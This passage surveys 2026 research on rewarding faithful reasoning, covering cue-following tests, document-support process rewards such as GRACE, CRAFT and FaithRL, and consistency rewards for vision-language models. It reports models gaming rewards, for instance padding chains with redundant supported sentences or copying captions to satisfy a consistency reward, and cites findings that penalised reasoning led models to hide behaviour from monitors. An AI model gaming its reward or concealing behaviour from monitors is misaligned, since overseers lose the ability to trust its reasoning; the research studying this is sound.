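Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points across datasets. The model's chains became more informative on two of the four main datasets. On the other two, the simulator improved mainly because the model's answers became more predictable. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU. A further experiment suggests why. When Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, the model had to guess which cue its chain should discuss, and often discussed the wrong one.

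*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites the contrast between 35 and 2 points as evidence that hint tests may overstate general performance. That seems right, although the two numbers are not directly comparable. The 35 points are in G-mean and the 2 points are in accuracy, and accuracy on general changes was already above 70% before training, which left less room to improve.

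Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes of model behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training models to write open explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results. A model may therefore learn to answer a specific question about its behaviour more easily than it learns to identify the right cause in an open explanation.

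### A better report is not changed reliance

Hase and Potts say that a trained model "may still rely on cues". The table compares what their training did on the question about Mars with what would have happened if training had removed the comment's influence.

| | Answer with the comment | Answer without it | Does the chain mention following the comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A (wrong) | B (right) | No |
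| After Counterfactual Simulation Training | A (wrong) | B (right) | Yes |
| If the comment had lost its influence | B (right) | B (right) | No |

The second and third rows would both earn a perfect score with an accurate simulator. In the second, the chain explains why the answer would change, and in the third, the answer would not change. The reward therefore does not by itself favor a model whose answer stays the same despite the comment.

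The weighting can even reward following cues. Without the chain, the simulator usually predicts that the cue made no difference, so it is wrong mainly when the cue changed the answer. In those cases, a good chain can correct the prediction and receive a weight of 5. Hase and Potts found that a larger weight can make the model follow cues more often, while a smaller one can make it follow them less. They chose 5 because it kept the rate roughly constant in large models, so the stable rate is partly a result of this choice.

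The new chains may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. When the cue influenced the answer, the rewriter must begin with the reasoning from the version without the cue, argue strongly for that version's answer, and then announce a change of mind. The rewritten chain correctly shows what would happen without the comment, but the original model may never have considered B and then deferred. It may have picked A as soon as it read the comment.

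After training, the model writes this story before it answers, so the story could now affect the answer. Deleting the sentence in which the model decides to defer would test this. If the answer changed to B, the model would be relying on that sentence. If it stayed at A, the comment would still be determining the answer directly. Hase and Potts do not report such a test, so their results show that the chains became more informative but do not show whether the model relies on them more.

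Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which is accurate reporting, from causal faithfulness, which is reliance on the chain. They rewarded only explanatory faithfulness. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model earned a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or omitted one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

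In this design, the model answers first and then explains the answer in a new context, so the answer cannot depend on the explanation. For inserted words, the correlation between their influence on the answer and their mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.40 for a Qwen model of the same size. The reward always used the model's answers from before this training, so Cheah and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards those answers rather than from better explanations.

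A reader's success also needs to be compared with a baseline. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a small set of cases in which a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result did not show that the chain had helped. Hase and Potts guard against this by also having the simulator predict without the chain.

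A reader can also misjudge an analysis when it has all the information it needs. The same paper reports that a jury of three language models judged 59 analyses of software security while given the correct answers. The jury's verdict was right for 42% of them, whereas always choosing the most common verdict would have been right for 53%. A reward based on a reader's judgements will pass such errors on to the model being trained.

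OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising what reasoning says has led models to stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it. Counterfactual Simulation Training instead encourages models to mention the behaviour. This is more useful to someone monitoring the model, who can discount an answer when the reasoning openly defers to a planted comment, than to someone who reads only the answer.

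Consistency training also targets reliance on cues directly, by teaching a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of it to two small models that answered without written reasoning. All four made the models follow wrong cues of the trained kind less often. But correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give the cue less weight without learning to judge whether it was right. The training usually had a much weaker effect when the cue came after the answer options.

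## Rewarding steps that the supplied documents support

A model should use the documents a user supplies, even though it should not let a planted hint decide its answer. Suppose a user asks when the singer who wrote "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. One document names Freddie Mercury as the writer, and another gives the year of his death as 1991. The model could reach 1991 by combining the two documents, recalling the year from its training, or guessing, and an outcome reward would be the same in each case.

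Some researchers therefore add a process reward for source support, which credits a step only if the documents back it. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, count a step as supported only if the documents state or logically imply each of its claims. A step that includes a claim from elsewhere fails, even if the claim is true. One of their examples asks for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. A model wrote that the team comes from Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and gave the expected answer, Stockholm Arlanda Airport. None of the documents placed Bromma in Stockholm, so the model supplied that fact from memory.

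Pham and colleagues had people label, step by step, a set of chains on which automated judges had disagreed. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended at the right answer, though the rate for ordinary chains may differ. A model can also make an unsupported step and still reach the right answer without relying on memory or luck. In one example, a model misread a principle about fraud, corrected itself in the next step and answered correctly, but the misreading still counted against the chain.

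### Turning step labels into a reward

The GRACE questions come from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor and LogiQA come from exams and test deduction from a single passage. Ten models wrote about 640,000 reasoning steps. Three language models, including two of the ten, judged each step, and all three gave the same verdict on 79.2% of the steps. For training, Pham and colleagues selected 6,915 reasoning chains on which the judges largely agreed, half of which had no unsupported steps.

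They used these labels to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a process reward model, much like those that score steps in mathematics. During reinforcement learning, it marks each step as supported or unsupported, and the reward is

total reward = answer score + supported steps / all steps − format penalty

The answer score (F1) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the answer match the reference. The format penalty is 1 if the response lacks numbered steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise.

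Because the outcome and process rewards are added together, good support can make up for a worse answer. An answer that scores 0.5 and has only supported steps earns 1.5, while a perfect answer with one supported step in three earns 1.33. A model can also raise its process reward by quoting the documents. If two of its three steps are supported, its process reward is 0.67, and adding three accurate but useless quotations raises this to 0.83.

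### Results at three model sizes

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then judged what share of the steps had support.

| Model | Training | Answer score, exam passages | Answer score, Wikipedia | Support, Qwen judge | Support, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer score only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
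| 1.7B | Answer score and support | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer score only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer score and support | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer score only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer score and support | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The case for the process reward is clearest in the smallest model. Training on answers alone improved the model's answers but lowered its support score from the Qwen judge from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the process reward raised the score to 74.6 and improved the answers further.

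At 4 billion parameters, training on answers alone did not lower support, and adding the process reward raised it by only 1.0 point under one judge and 0.6 under the other. At 8 billion, the process reward raised support by 3.0 and 2.3 points, but much of this gain offset a drop from answer-only training. Support ended only 0.8 and 1.4 points higher than in the untrained model.

Larger models had fewer unsupported steps to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The reward model may also have failed to detect some of their mistakes, since it was no larger than they were. On the human-labelled steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the GRACE labels scored 68.6 out of 100 at detecting unsupported steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, scored 81.5.

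The process reward does better than answer-only training in every comparison in the table, but the comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs. Without repeat runs, the gains in support at 4 billion parameters are too small to distinguish from chance.

### A sum of four rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, split the reward into more parts. Their method, CRAFT, has a model write a plan, list the documents it will use, reason from them and then answer. It adds four rewards with equal weights:

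total reward = format + citations + judge's checks + exact answer

The citation reward is 1 if the model lists exactly the documents it needs and 0.5 if the list is partly right. For the third reward, a language model checks four things: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

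On MuSiQue, CRAFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact answers from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its chains that passed the judge's overall verdict from 58.5% to 83.9%. Training with only the other three rewards produced most of this gain, reaching 51.5% and 82.0%. Across three datasets and four response templates, adding the judge's reward raised the pass rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points and exact answers by 1.6 to 2.0 points. This small gain is probably real, because each template had its own pair of training runs, and the run with the judge's reward did better in all four pairs.

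The simplest template asks only for reasoning and an answer, so removing the judge leaves only the format and outcome rewards. Training with these two rewards raised the pass rate from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the rate fell slightly on HotpotQA, another set of Wikipedia questions. Answer-only training therefore does not always make reasoning less supported, although it did for two of the three GRACE models.

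In smaller models, support and accuracy can differ widely. With two of the templates, a half-billion-parameter model trained with CRAFT gave no exact answers on any dataset, but 84% to 92% of its chains passed the judge. With a template that had no document list, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 31.9% of MuSiQue questions correctly, but only 0.75% of its chains passed, down from 38.5% before training. Training used the judge's reward in both cases. That reward gave partial credit for each check, while the final test used a single overall verdict, so a model could earn much of the reward and still fail the test.

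### Setting the reward from the model's starting point

Two unrelated methods from 2026 have the name FaithRL. The first, from Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, also teaches a model to say "I don't know" when the documents do not contain enough information. Its outcome reward uses the model's accuracy and error rate before training:

- A right answer earns the starting error rate.
- An unnecessary refusal earns 0.
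- A wrong answer loses the starting accuracy.

A refusal counts as a right answer if the documents lack something the question requires. Qwen2.5-7B began with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on a version of MuSiQue that includes such questions. At those rates, a right answer gets a reward of 0.163 and a wrong one gets −0.592. On a question with enough information, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model has at least a 78% chance of being right (0.592 divided by 0.755).

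A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compares each sentence of the reasoning chain with the facts needed for the answer. The update then reinforces only the supported sentences if the rollout has a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported ones if the advantage is negative. The advantages depend only on the outcome reward, so a well-supported wrong answer cannot rank above a right one. The update does not reinforce accurate but irrelevant quotations, because the Llama model checks sentences only against the necessary facts, not everything in the documents.

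Training with FaithRL raised the share of supported sentences in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning chains from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over three test sets, 82.4% of the model's responses were right and 7.3% were wrong after FaithRL, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% after GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 84.3% and 9.8% after FaithRL, and 80.7% and 16.1% after GRPO.

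### Resampling from the supported part of a chain

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FaithRL that rewards individual sentences. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, whether or not it is supported.

The model soon learned to earn reward by padding its output with supported sentences that added no information. Nie and colleagues therefore penalized sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. The first near-repeat lost 0.2 of its reward, the second lost 0.4, and so on until the reward reached zero.

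The method also changes how the model samples rollouts. When the reward model finds an unsupported sentence, a program cuts the chain just before it and has the language model continue from there. The original chain and the new one then enter the same GRPO group. Since they share a beginning, the difference in their rewards mostly affects their endings, and the update favours the ending of the chain with the higher reward.

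The table gives averages over five reading tests. Here support means the share of final answers that the documents back, according to Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward only | FaithRL with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Answer score | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| | Support | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Answer score | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
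| | Support | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer score | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| | Support | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

Resampling contributed much of the improvement. With the sentence rewards and penalties but no resampling, the DeepSeek model's answer score was 54.3 and its support score was 67.2, only one point above the untrained model's 66.2.

The reasoning also improved. On questions about news articles that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% of the reasoning chain before training to 7.5% after. With only an outcome reward, more chains contained unsupported sentences as training went on, even though the final answers became better supported.

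Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported sentences reflect real misreadings. They took reasoning chains that contained such sentences but ended at the right answer, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that exploited the same mistakes. The untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors from each set of five. They still suggest that many of the unsupported sentences reflected real misreadings and not just careless wording.

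The DeepSeek model also did better on these questions after FaithRL, giving supported answers to 65.5% of them, compared with 52.9% after outcome-only training. This 12.6-point lead is about twice the lead on the original news questions, so FaithRL seems to have improved how the model reads documents as well as how it writes about them.

### Does the judge resemble the reward model?

If the same grader model both assigns rewards and evaluates the results, the language model being trained can exploit the grader's blind spots without lowering the final score. The four studies differ in how well they guard against this.

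| Study | Scored steps during training | Judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on labels from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Gui and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1, a small hallucination detector | Qwen3-32B |

The two judges in the GRACE experiment are not fully independent of the reward model, because Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model helped label its training data. If both tend to accept a plausible inference that the documents do not support, the reward model will have learned to accept it too, and neither judge will detect when a trained model exploits this. Pham and colleagues had people label chains to test how well models detect unsupported steps, but they did not have people check the chains from their reinforcement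 learning experiment.

A more obvious problem, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that CRAFT uses one model for both jobs. To check the judge, two people assessed 500 chains from the trained 7-billion-parameter model. They agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time on whether the documents supported the claims. The judge passed 400 chains and the people passed 392, so the judge was only slightly too generous overall. But the people did not assess chains from a model trained without the judge's reward. The 1.6-percentage-point difference in pass rates is also nearly as large as the average gain of 1.9 points from that reward.

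Nie and colleagues' results are the most convincing on this point, because their reward model, HHEM-2.1, and their judge come from different developers. They also tried Qwen3-8B as the reward model, which is much more similar to the judge. If similarity inflated the results, this version should have scored higher. Qwen3-1.7B's support score was 90.1 before training. It rose to 91.5 with HHEM-2.1 but fell to 83.4 with Qwen3-8B.

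### Taking information away

Even a perfect judge of support would establish only that a step matches a document. The model may have recalled that Freddie Mercury died in 1991, settled on that answer, and then found the sentence that confirms it. Every step would be supported, but the document would not have determined the answer. Pham and colleagues similarly distinguish between support from the context and an accurate account of the model's own reasoning. Liu and colleagues likewise do not claim that a supported chain reveals how the model computed its answer.

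Testing whether a model relies on a document requires removing or changing the document. Of the four studies, only Gui and colleagues' comes close to doing this with trained models. For 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, they removed a document needed to answer the question and checked whether the model refused to answer. MuSiQue already had a version with unanswerable questions. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the three test sets.

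| Training | Right answers, information complete | Answered anyway, information missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 12.5% |
| GRPO with step credit | 71.3% | 15.7% |
| GRPO with the starting-point reward | 68.6% | 8.9% |
| FaithRL (both changes) | 70.7% | 5.9% |

FaithRL halved the rate at which the model answered without enough information, but the model also answered fewer questions correctly when the information was complete. The overall accuracy figures don't show this loss because they count justified refusals as correct. The Llama model lost less accuracy and had a larger drop in unjustified answers. Its accuracy with complete information was 77.0% with FaithRL and 80.2% with GRPO, and it answered without enough information 8.3% of the time with FaithRL and 18.9% with GRPO.

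Crediting supported steps contributed to this improvement only in combination with the starting-point reward, which depends only on outcomes. When step credit was the only change to GRPO, the model refused more often when it had all the information and slightly less often when it did not, so its decisions to answer matched the available information less closely than after ordinary GRPO. The starting-point reward did more than step credit to stop unjustified answers.

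The test also leaves out the questions that would best reveal reliance on memory. After removing a document, Gui and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B try each question 32 times and discarded the question if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable way to build a set of unanswerable questions, but it discards most questions that the model could answer from memory, so the results cannot show how often a trained model would answer from memory while citing the documents.

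Every trained version in the table also earned a reward for refusing when information was missing. The refusals show that the contents of the documents affected whether the model answered, but not that it took its answers from the documents.

### Changing what a document says

None of the four studies changed a fact in a document to see whether a trained model's answer changed with it. For the question about Freddie Mercury, an experimenter could replace 1991 with 1994 in the document. A model that relies on the document should answer 1994, while one that relies on memory should still answer 1991. Comparing models trained with and without a support reward would show whether the reward had increased reliance on the document. For models that answer questions about images, the experimenter could swap the picture instead. A model might reject a date that contradicts its memory, but using invented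 people and places would avoid this problem.

Nie and colleagues masked sentences in the document and in the reasoning chain, one at a time, and measured how much each masking lowered the probability the model assigned to its own answer. They used this only to find the steps that mattered most, and then counted how many of those steps had support. With the same method, they could have measured reliance on the document itself by comparing the effect of masking document sentences before and after training.

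A support reward could make reliance on memory harder to see. In the airport example, a reader could tell from the sentence about Bromma that the model had used outside knowledge. The GRACE reward penalises that sentence, and the model can avoid the penalty by finding evidence in the documents or by leaving the sentence out. An agent that runs its own searches can also look for a document that agrees with the answer it already has.

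Altered documents could also serve as training data. If an altered document gives the date as 1994 and only the answer 1994 is rewarded, a model that answers from memory gets no reward, so the outcome reward alone would favour relying on the document. However, the model might also learn to rely on documents that are wrong.

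## Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer in image tasks

A vision-language model can base its answer on an image or on the text beside it. When the two conflict, the answer usually shows which one the model relied on. Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) used such conflicts in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* to test five models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, all from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL. They then trained their own versions, some with a reward for answer consistency.

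### Three changes to the prompt

One test photograph shows carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and the question asks what the item in between is. The tests leave the picture alone and change the text in one of three ways:

- Wrong caption: a sentence before the question describes the item as celery sticks.
- Wrong reasoning: the model's chain opens with the false claim about celery, and the model continues from there.
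- Suppressed reasoning: a line of filler takes the place of the chain, so the model has to answer at once.

These models rarely needed to write out their reasoning to answer correctly. When the reasoning was suppressed, accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.3 percentage points.

Misleading text did much more damage. The damage came from the content of the text, since an empty caption ("This is an image.") left accuracy almost unchanged and a correct caption raised it. Warning the models that the caption might be wrong recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy when the caption was correct. The models were evidently not checking the caption against the picture. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) likewise reports that text pointing to a particular wrong option lowered accuracy more than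 irrelevant or contradictory text did, and that resistance did not increase steadily with model size.

Zhao and colleagues also gave models a sentence that placed an object on the wrong side of the picture, then asked them to draw a box around a described object. The sentence reduced the overlap with the correct box by 6% in the original Qwen model, and by 6%, 13%, 39% and 52% in four of the models trained from it. Reinforcement learning therefore did not reliably make models rely more on the image, and some training recipes may have made them rely on it less.

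Models in these tests sometimes answer wrongly even when they see the image correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of four commercial models in the study, counted four bananas in a picture captioned as having none. It then answered zero, reasoning that the caption was a premise of the puzzle. The commercial models were generally harder to mislead than the open ones.

### Checking whether the chain and the answer agree

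Zhao and colleagues measured answer consistency by giving another model, Qwen3-32B, the question, the reasoning chain and the answer. It judged whether the chain's final conclusion matched the answer, regardless of whether either was right. A response passes if its chain concludes "celery" and its answer is "celery", and a response with no chain also passes. On 600 responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.8% of the time. It was slightly stricter, passing 65.3% of the responses while the annotators passed 70.8%.

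The researchers call this property faithfulness, but they caution that it is only agreement between two pieces of text. It does not show that the chain reflects the model's internal computation.

Consistency can conflict with reliance on the image. In the wrong-reasoning test, a model that answers "carrots" after reasoning about celery has resisted the false text, but the judge marks its response as inconsistent and would accept "celery" instead. The models that best withstood misleading text were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. The ideal response would correct the reasoning and then answer "carrots", making it both consistent and right.

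### Accuracy rose while consistency drifted

Zhao and colleagues did their own training runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO, with eight rollouts per question. The data included about 32,000 questions on spatial relations and 15,000 on counting, and some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A correctly formatted response earned a reward of 0.1, or 1 if its answer was also right. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent generally declined on unaltered questions.

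Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured a similar drift in *Faithful GRPO*. They trained the same Qwen model on spatial questions, first by imitation and then with rewards for accuracy and format. Over 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found inconsistency between reasoning and answers throughout the training of four Qwen vision-language models on spatial, mathematical and puzzle questions. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. The models must have based at least some of those answers on something other than their stated conclusion, perhaps the image itself.

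### Training with altered captions

Zhao and colleagues then added misleading and helpful text to the training questions on spatial relations and counting. Each question had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of getting a wrong caption, a correct caption, wrong opening reasoning or correct opening reasoning. Helpful text was necessary because a model that saw only false captions could learn to reject every caption without looking at the picture.

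This training brought accuracy with wrong captions close to accuracy on unaltered questions. In successful responses, the model often ignored the caption and described the scene from scratch. Wrong opening reasoning remained harder to overcome, possibly because models learn to continue reasoning that has already begun. Consistency between reasoning and answer still gradually fell, so learning to resist wrong captions did not teach the model to make the two agree.

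The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

Adding the geometry problems improved accuracy on other visual tasks, but this may not mean, as they suggest, that the model grounded its answers better. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the same geometry collection but replaced every training picture with a blank gray one. When tested with real pictures, the 7-billion-parameter model still showed 78% of the improvement that training with real pictures had produced. A gain on visual questions can therefore come largely from training that doesn't teach the model to use images.

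### Giving credit only for consistent right answers

In a further run, Zhao and colleagues made the outcome reward conditional on consistency. A right answer counted only if a Qwen3 judge found that it matched the chain:

reward = outcome reward × consistency

where both terms are 0 or 1. (This leaves out the small format reward.) Accuracy and consistency now stayed close together, including on questions with wrong captions. On unaltered questions, the share of responses that were both right and consistent generally improved.

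The model also became too dependent on misleading text. The reward is the same whether the chain follows from the picture or repeats a caption, as long as the answer is right and matches the chain. Consistency also does not show that the answer relies on the chain. Running the suppressed-reasoning test before and after this training could help to check whether it does.

### Why the two remedies failed together

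Altered captions had improved robustness and the new reward had restored consistency, so combining them made sense. In early attempts, training became unstable and often collapsed. When the carrot photograph had the wrong caption, the model trained with both methods wrote one sentence about celery and answered "celery sticks". The model trained with altered captions alone described the orange sticks and answered correctly.

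Another question asked whether a person in a yellow hat stood to the right of someone in a rainbow sweater. The supplied reasoning wrongly placed the person on the right. The model trained with both remedies added "Therefore, the answer is 'right'" and answered "right" to a yes-or-no question. The model trained with altered text alone rechecked the image and answered "no".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combined reward favoured following helpful text. A correct caption supplies both an answer and a sentence that agrees with it, so a model that copies the caption earns the full reward. Correct opening reasoning makes this even easier because it already provides much of the reasoning chain.

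The payoff table illustrates the incentive with invented numbers. Half the supplied texts are helpful and half are misleading. When the model uses the picture, it answers correctly 70% of the time, but only 60% of those correct answers come with reasoning that matches the answer.

| What the model does | Helpful text | Misleading text | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the text | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
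| Uses the picture, outcome reward only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uses the picture, consistency required | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Checks the text against the picture without error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the outcome reward alone, a model earns more by using the picture (0.70) than by copying (0.50). Requiring consistency lowers the reward for using the picture to 0.42 but doesn't change the reward for copying, so copying becomes the better strategy.

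GRPO's normalisation gives the same result in this example. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight copies the text and the others succeed at the average rate. With the outcome reward alone, the copying rollout gets an advantage of about 0.6 when the text is helpful and −1.3 when it is misleading, so training discourages copying overall. When the reward requires consistency, the advantages are about 1.0 and −0.8, so training encourages copying overall.

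A model that could tell good text from bad would earn the full reward every time, so copying is never the best possible strategy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the starting model could not tell them apart and that copying was easier to learn. This explanation is a hypothesis, which they support with examples rather than a measured rate of copying.

The order of training might matter. In the table's example, using the picture earns more reward than copying the caption when over 71% of the right answers have matching reasoning chains. An experimenter could therefore train for consistency on unaltered questions first and introduce captions later. Making most captions misleading would also reduce the reward for copying, but it could lead the model to reject every caption again.

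### A caption shortcut without a consistency reward

The shortcut can arise without a consistency reward. Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pictures of labelled points on a grid. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The pictures come in pairs. In one pair, the question stays the same but the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. A model that ignores the picture can get both right only if its answers vary and it gets lucky.

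Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for the format. After 30 updates, accuracy on new, more crowded pictures had risen by 32 percentage points on average. Training with blank pictures produced almost no improvement. Further training with real pictures raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%, but it dropped to zero when blank pictures replaced the test images. This is strong evidence that the model learned from the pictures and relied on them.

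Ye and colleagues then gave each training picture an accurate caption from which the model could work out the answer. By the end, 97% to 99% of the model's training answers were correct, but its accuracy on new pictures without captions had risen by only 12 points. The captions had let the model earn the reward without learning to find the point in the picture.

These captions were always accurate, so training did not push the model to learn when to disregard them. The experiment also shows that changing the questions can increase reliance on the image without any process reward. However, it used simple diagrams, and it is harder to make the image necessary with ordinary photographs because a model can often guess the answer from general knowledge.

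### Consistency as a constraint

Most consistency rewards are added to other rewards. For example, the "constraints" in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) are a weighted bonus added to the accuracy reward.

Kancheti and colleagues instead set minimum levels for three scores: answer consistency, the share of the chain's visual claims that match the picture (a form of source support, with the image as the source), and how well any boxes the model draws match the correct regions. The first two count only on right answers, so the model cannot meet the targets with well-argued wrong answers.

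Each score has a weight that starts at 1 and changes after every update:

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (target − average score)

The weight must stay between 0 and 5. If the target for consistency is 0.95 and the average is 0.75, the weight rises by 0.01. It falls once the average exceeds the target. The method normalises each score separately within a group, multiplies it by its weight and adds it to the advantage for accuracy and format. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights change according to how far the model is from each target.

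The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of spatial questions and the share of inconsistent responses.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
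| All three scores, adjusting weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed weights gave most of the benefit. Letting the weights adjust added 0.8 points of accuracy but left slightly more inconsistency, so separate normalisation seems to matter more than the constraint itself. Contrary to what Kancheti and colleagues suggest, separate normalisation cannot get a training signal from a score that is the same for every rollout in a group.

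More than half of the full method's gain in average accuracy came from one benchmark, MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. After training with rewards for accuracy and format alone, 57.1% of responses on MindCube were inconsistent, the highest rate among the seven benchmarks. This fits the idea that contradictory reasoning was lowering accuracy, though other explanations are possible.

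Cao and colleagues also normalised consistency separately, using fixed weights and a small trained model as the judge. Compared with training on accuracy and format, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. In the best case, a 7-billion-parameter model's inconsistency on visual puzzles fell from 30.2% to 5.0%. A 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent, so better agreement cannot explain that gain.

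Researchers can also apply a requirement on reasoning to the training data instead of the reward. In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one part of a reasoning chain at a time and kept only chains in which at least one removal turned a right answer into a wrong one. A judge also had to approve the chain's use of the picture. Training a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate 20,000 of these chains raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 79.0%, and reinforcement learning then added 0.5 points. The removals selected chains that affected the answer, but Gao, Lee and colleagues did not use them to test the finished model.

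### Do these models rely on the image?

Kancheti and colleagues measured accuracy, consistency and whether the visual claims in the chain of thought were true. None of these measures involves changing or removing the picture. The researchers used a different judge for evaluation than for training, which makes the improvement in the reasoning text more credible.

The tasks also seem to need little written reasoning. The original Qwen model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. Training on accuracy and format raised the score with reasoning to 65.2%, only one point above the original model's direct answers.

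Checking visual claims against the picture would catch a reasoning chain that copies a false caption, which a consistency check alone would miss. But the model could still copy a true, helpful caption instead of using the picture. The copied text would match the picture, agree with the answer and lead to the right answer, so it would pass every check on the text. Testing the constrained model with wrong captions would show whether it had learned to use the picture.

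Some methods alter the image to compute the reward. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes an exploratory reward that hides the region needed for the answer and measures how much the model's token probabilities change for the same response. It ranks the rollouts by this change and adds a bonus to the accuracy reward. Compared with accuracy-only training, this improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both of the benchmark's measures in three of four categories. The score adds up the changes over every token, so a model might raise it by describing the region at length, even if the answer does not depend on the description.

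*Faithful-MR1* (2026) also hides visual evidence to find the words whose probabilities depend on it. It then rewards correct answers when the model attends to the image more at those words than at others. Hiding the evidence measures dependence directly, but the reward is based on attention instead.

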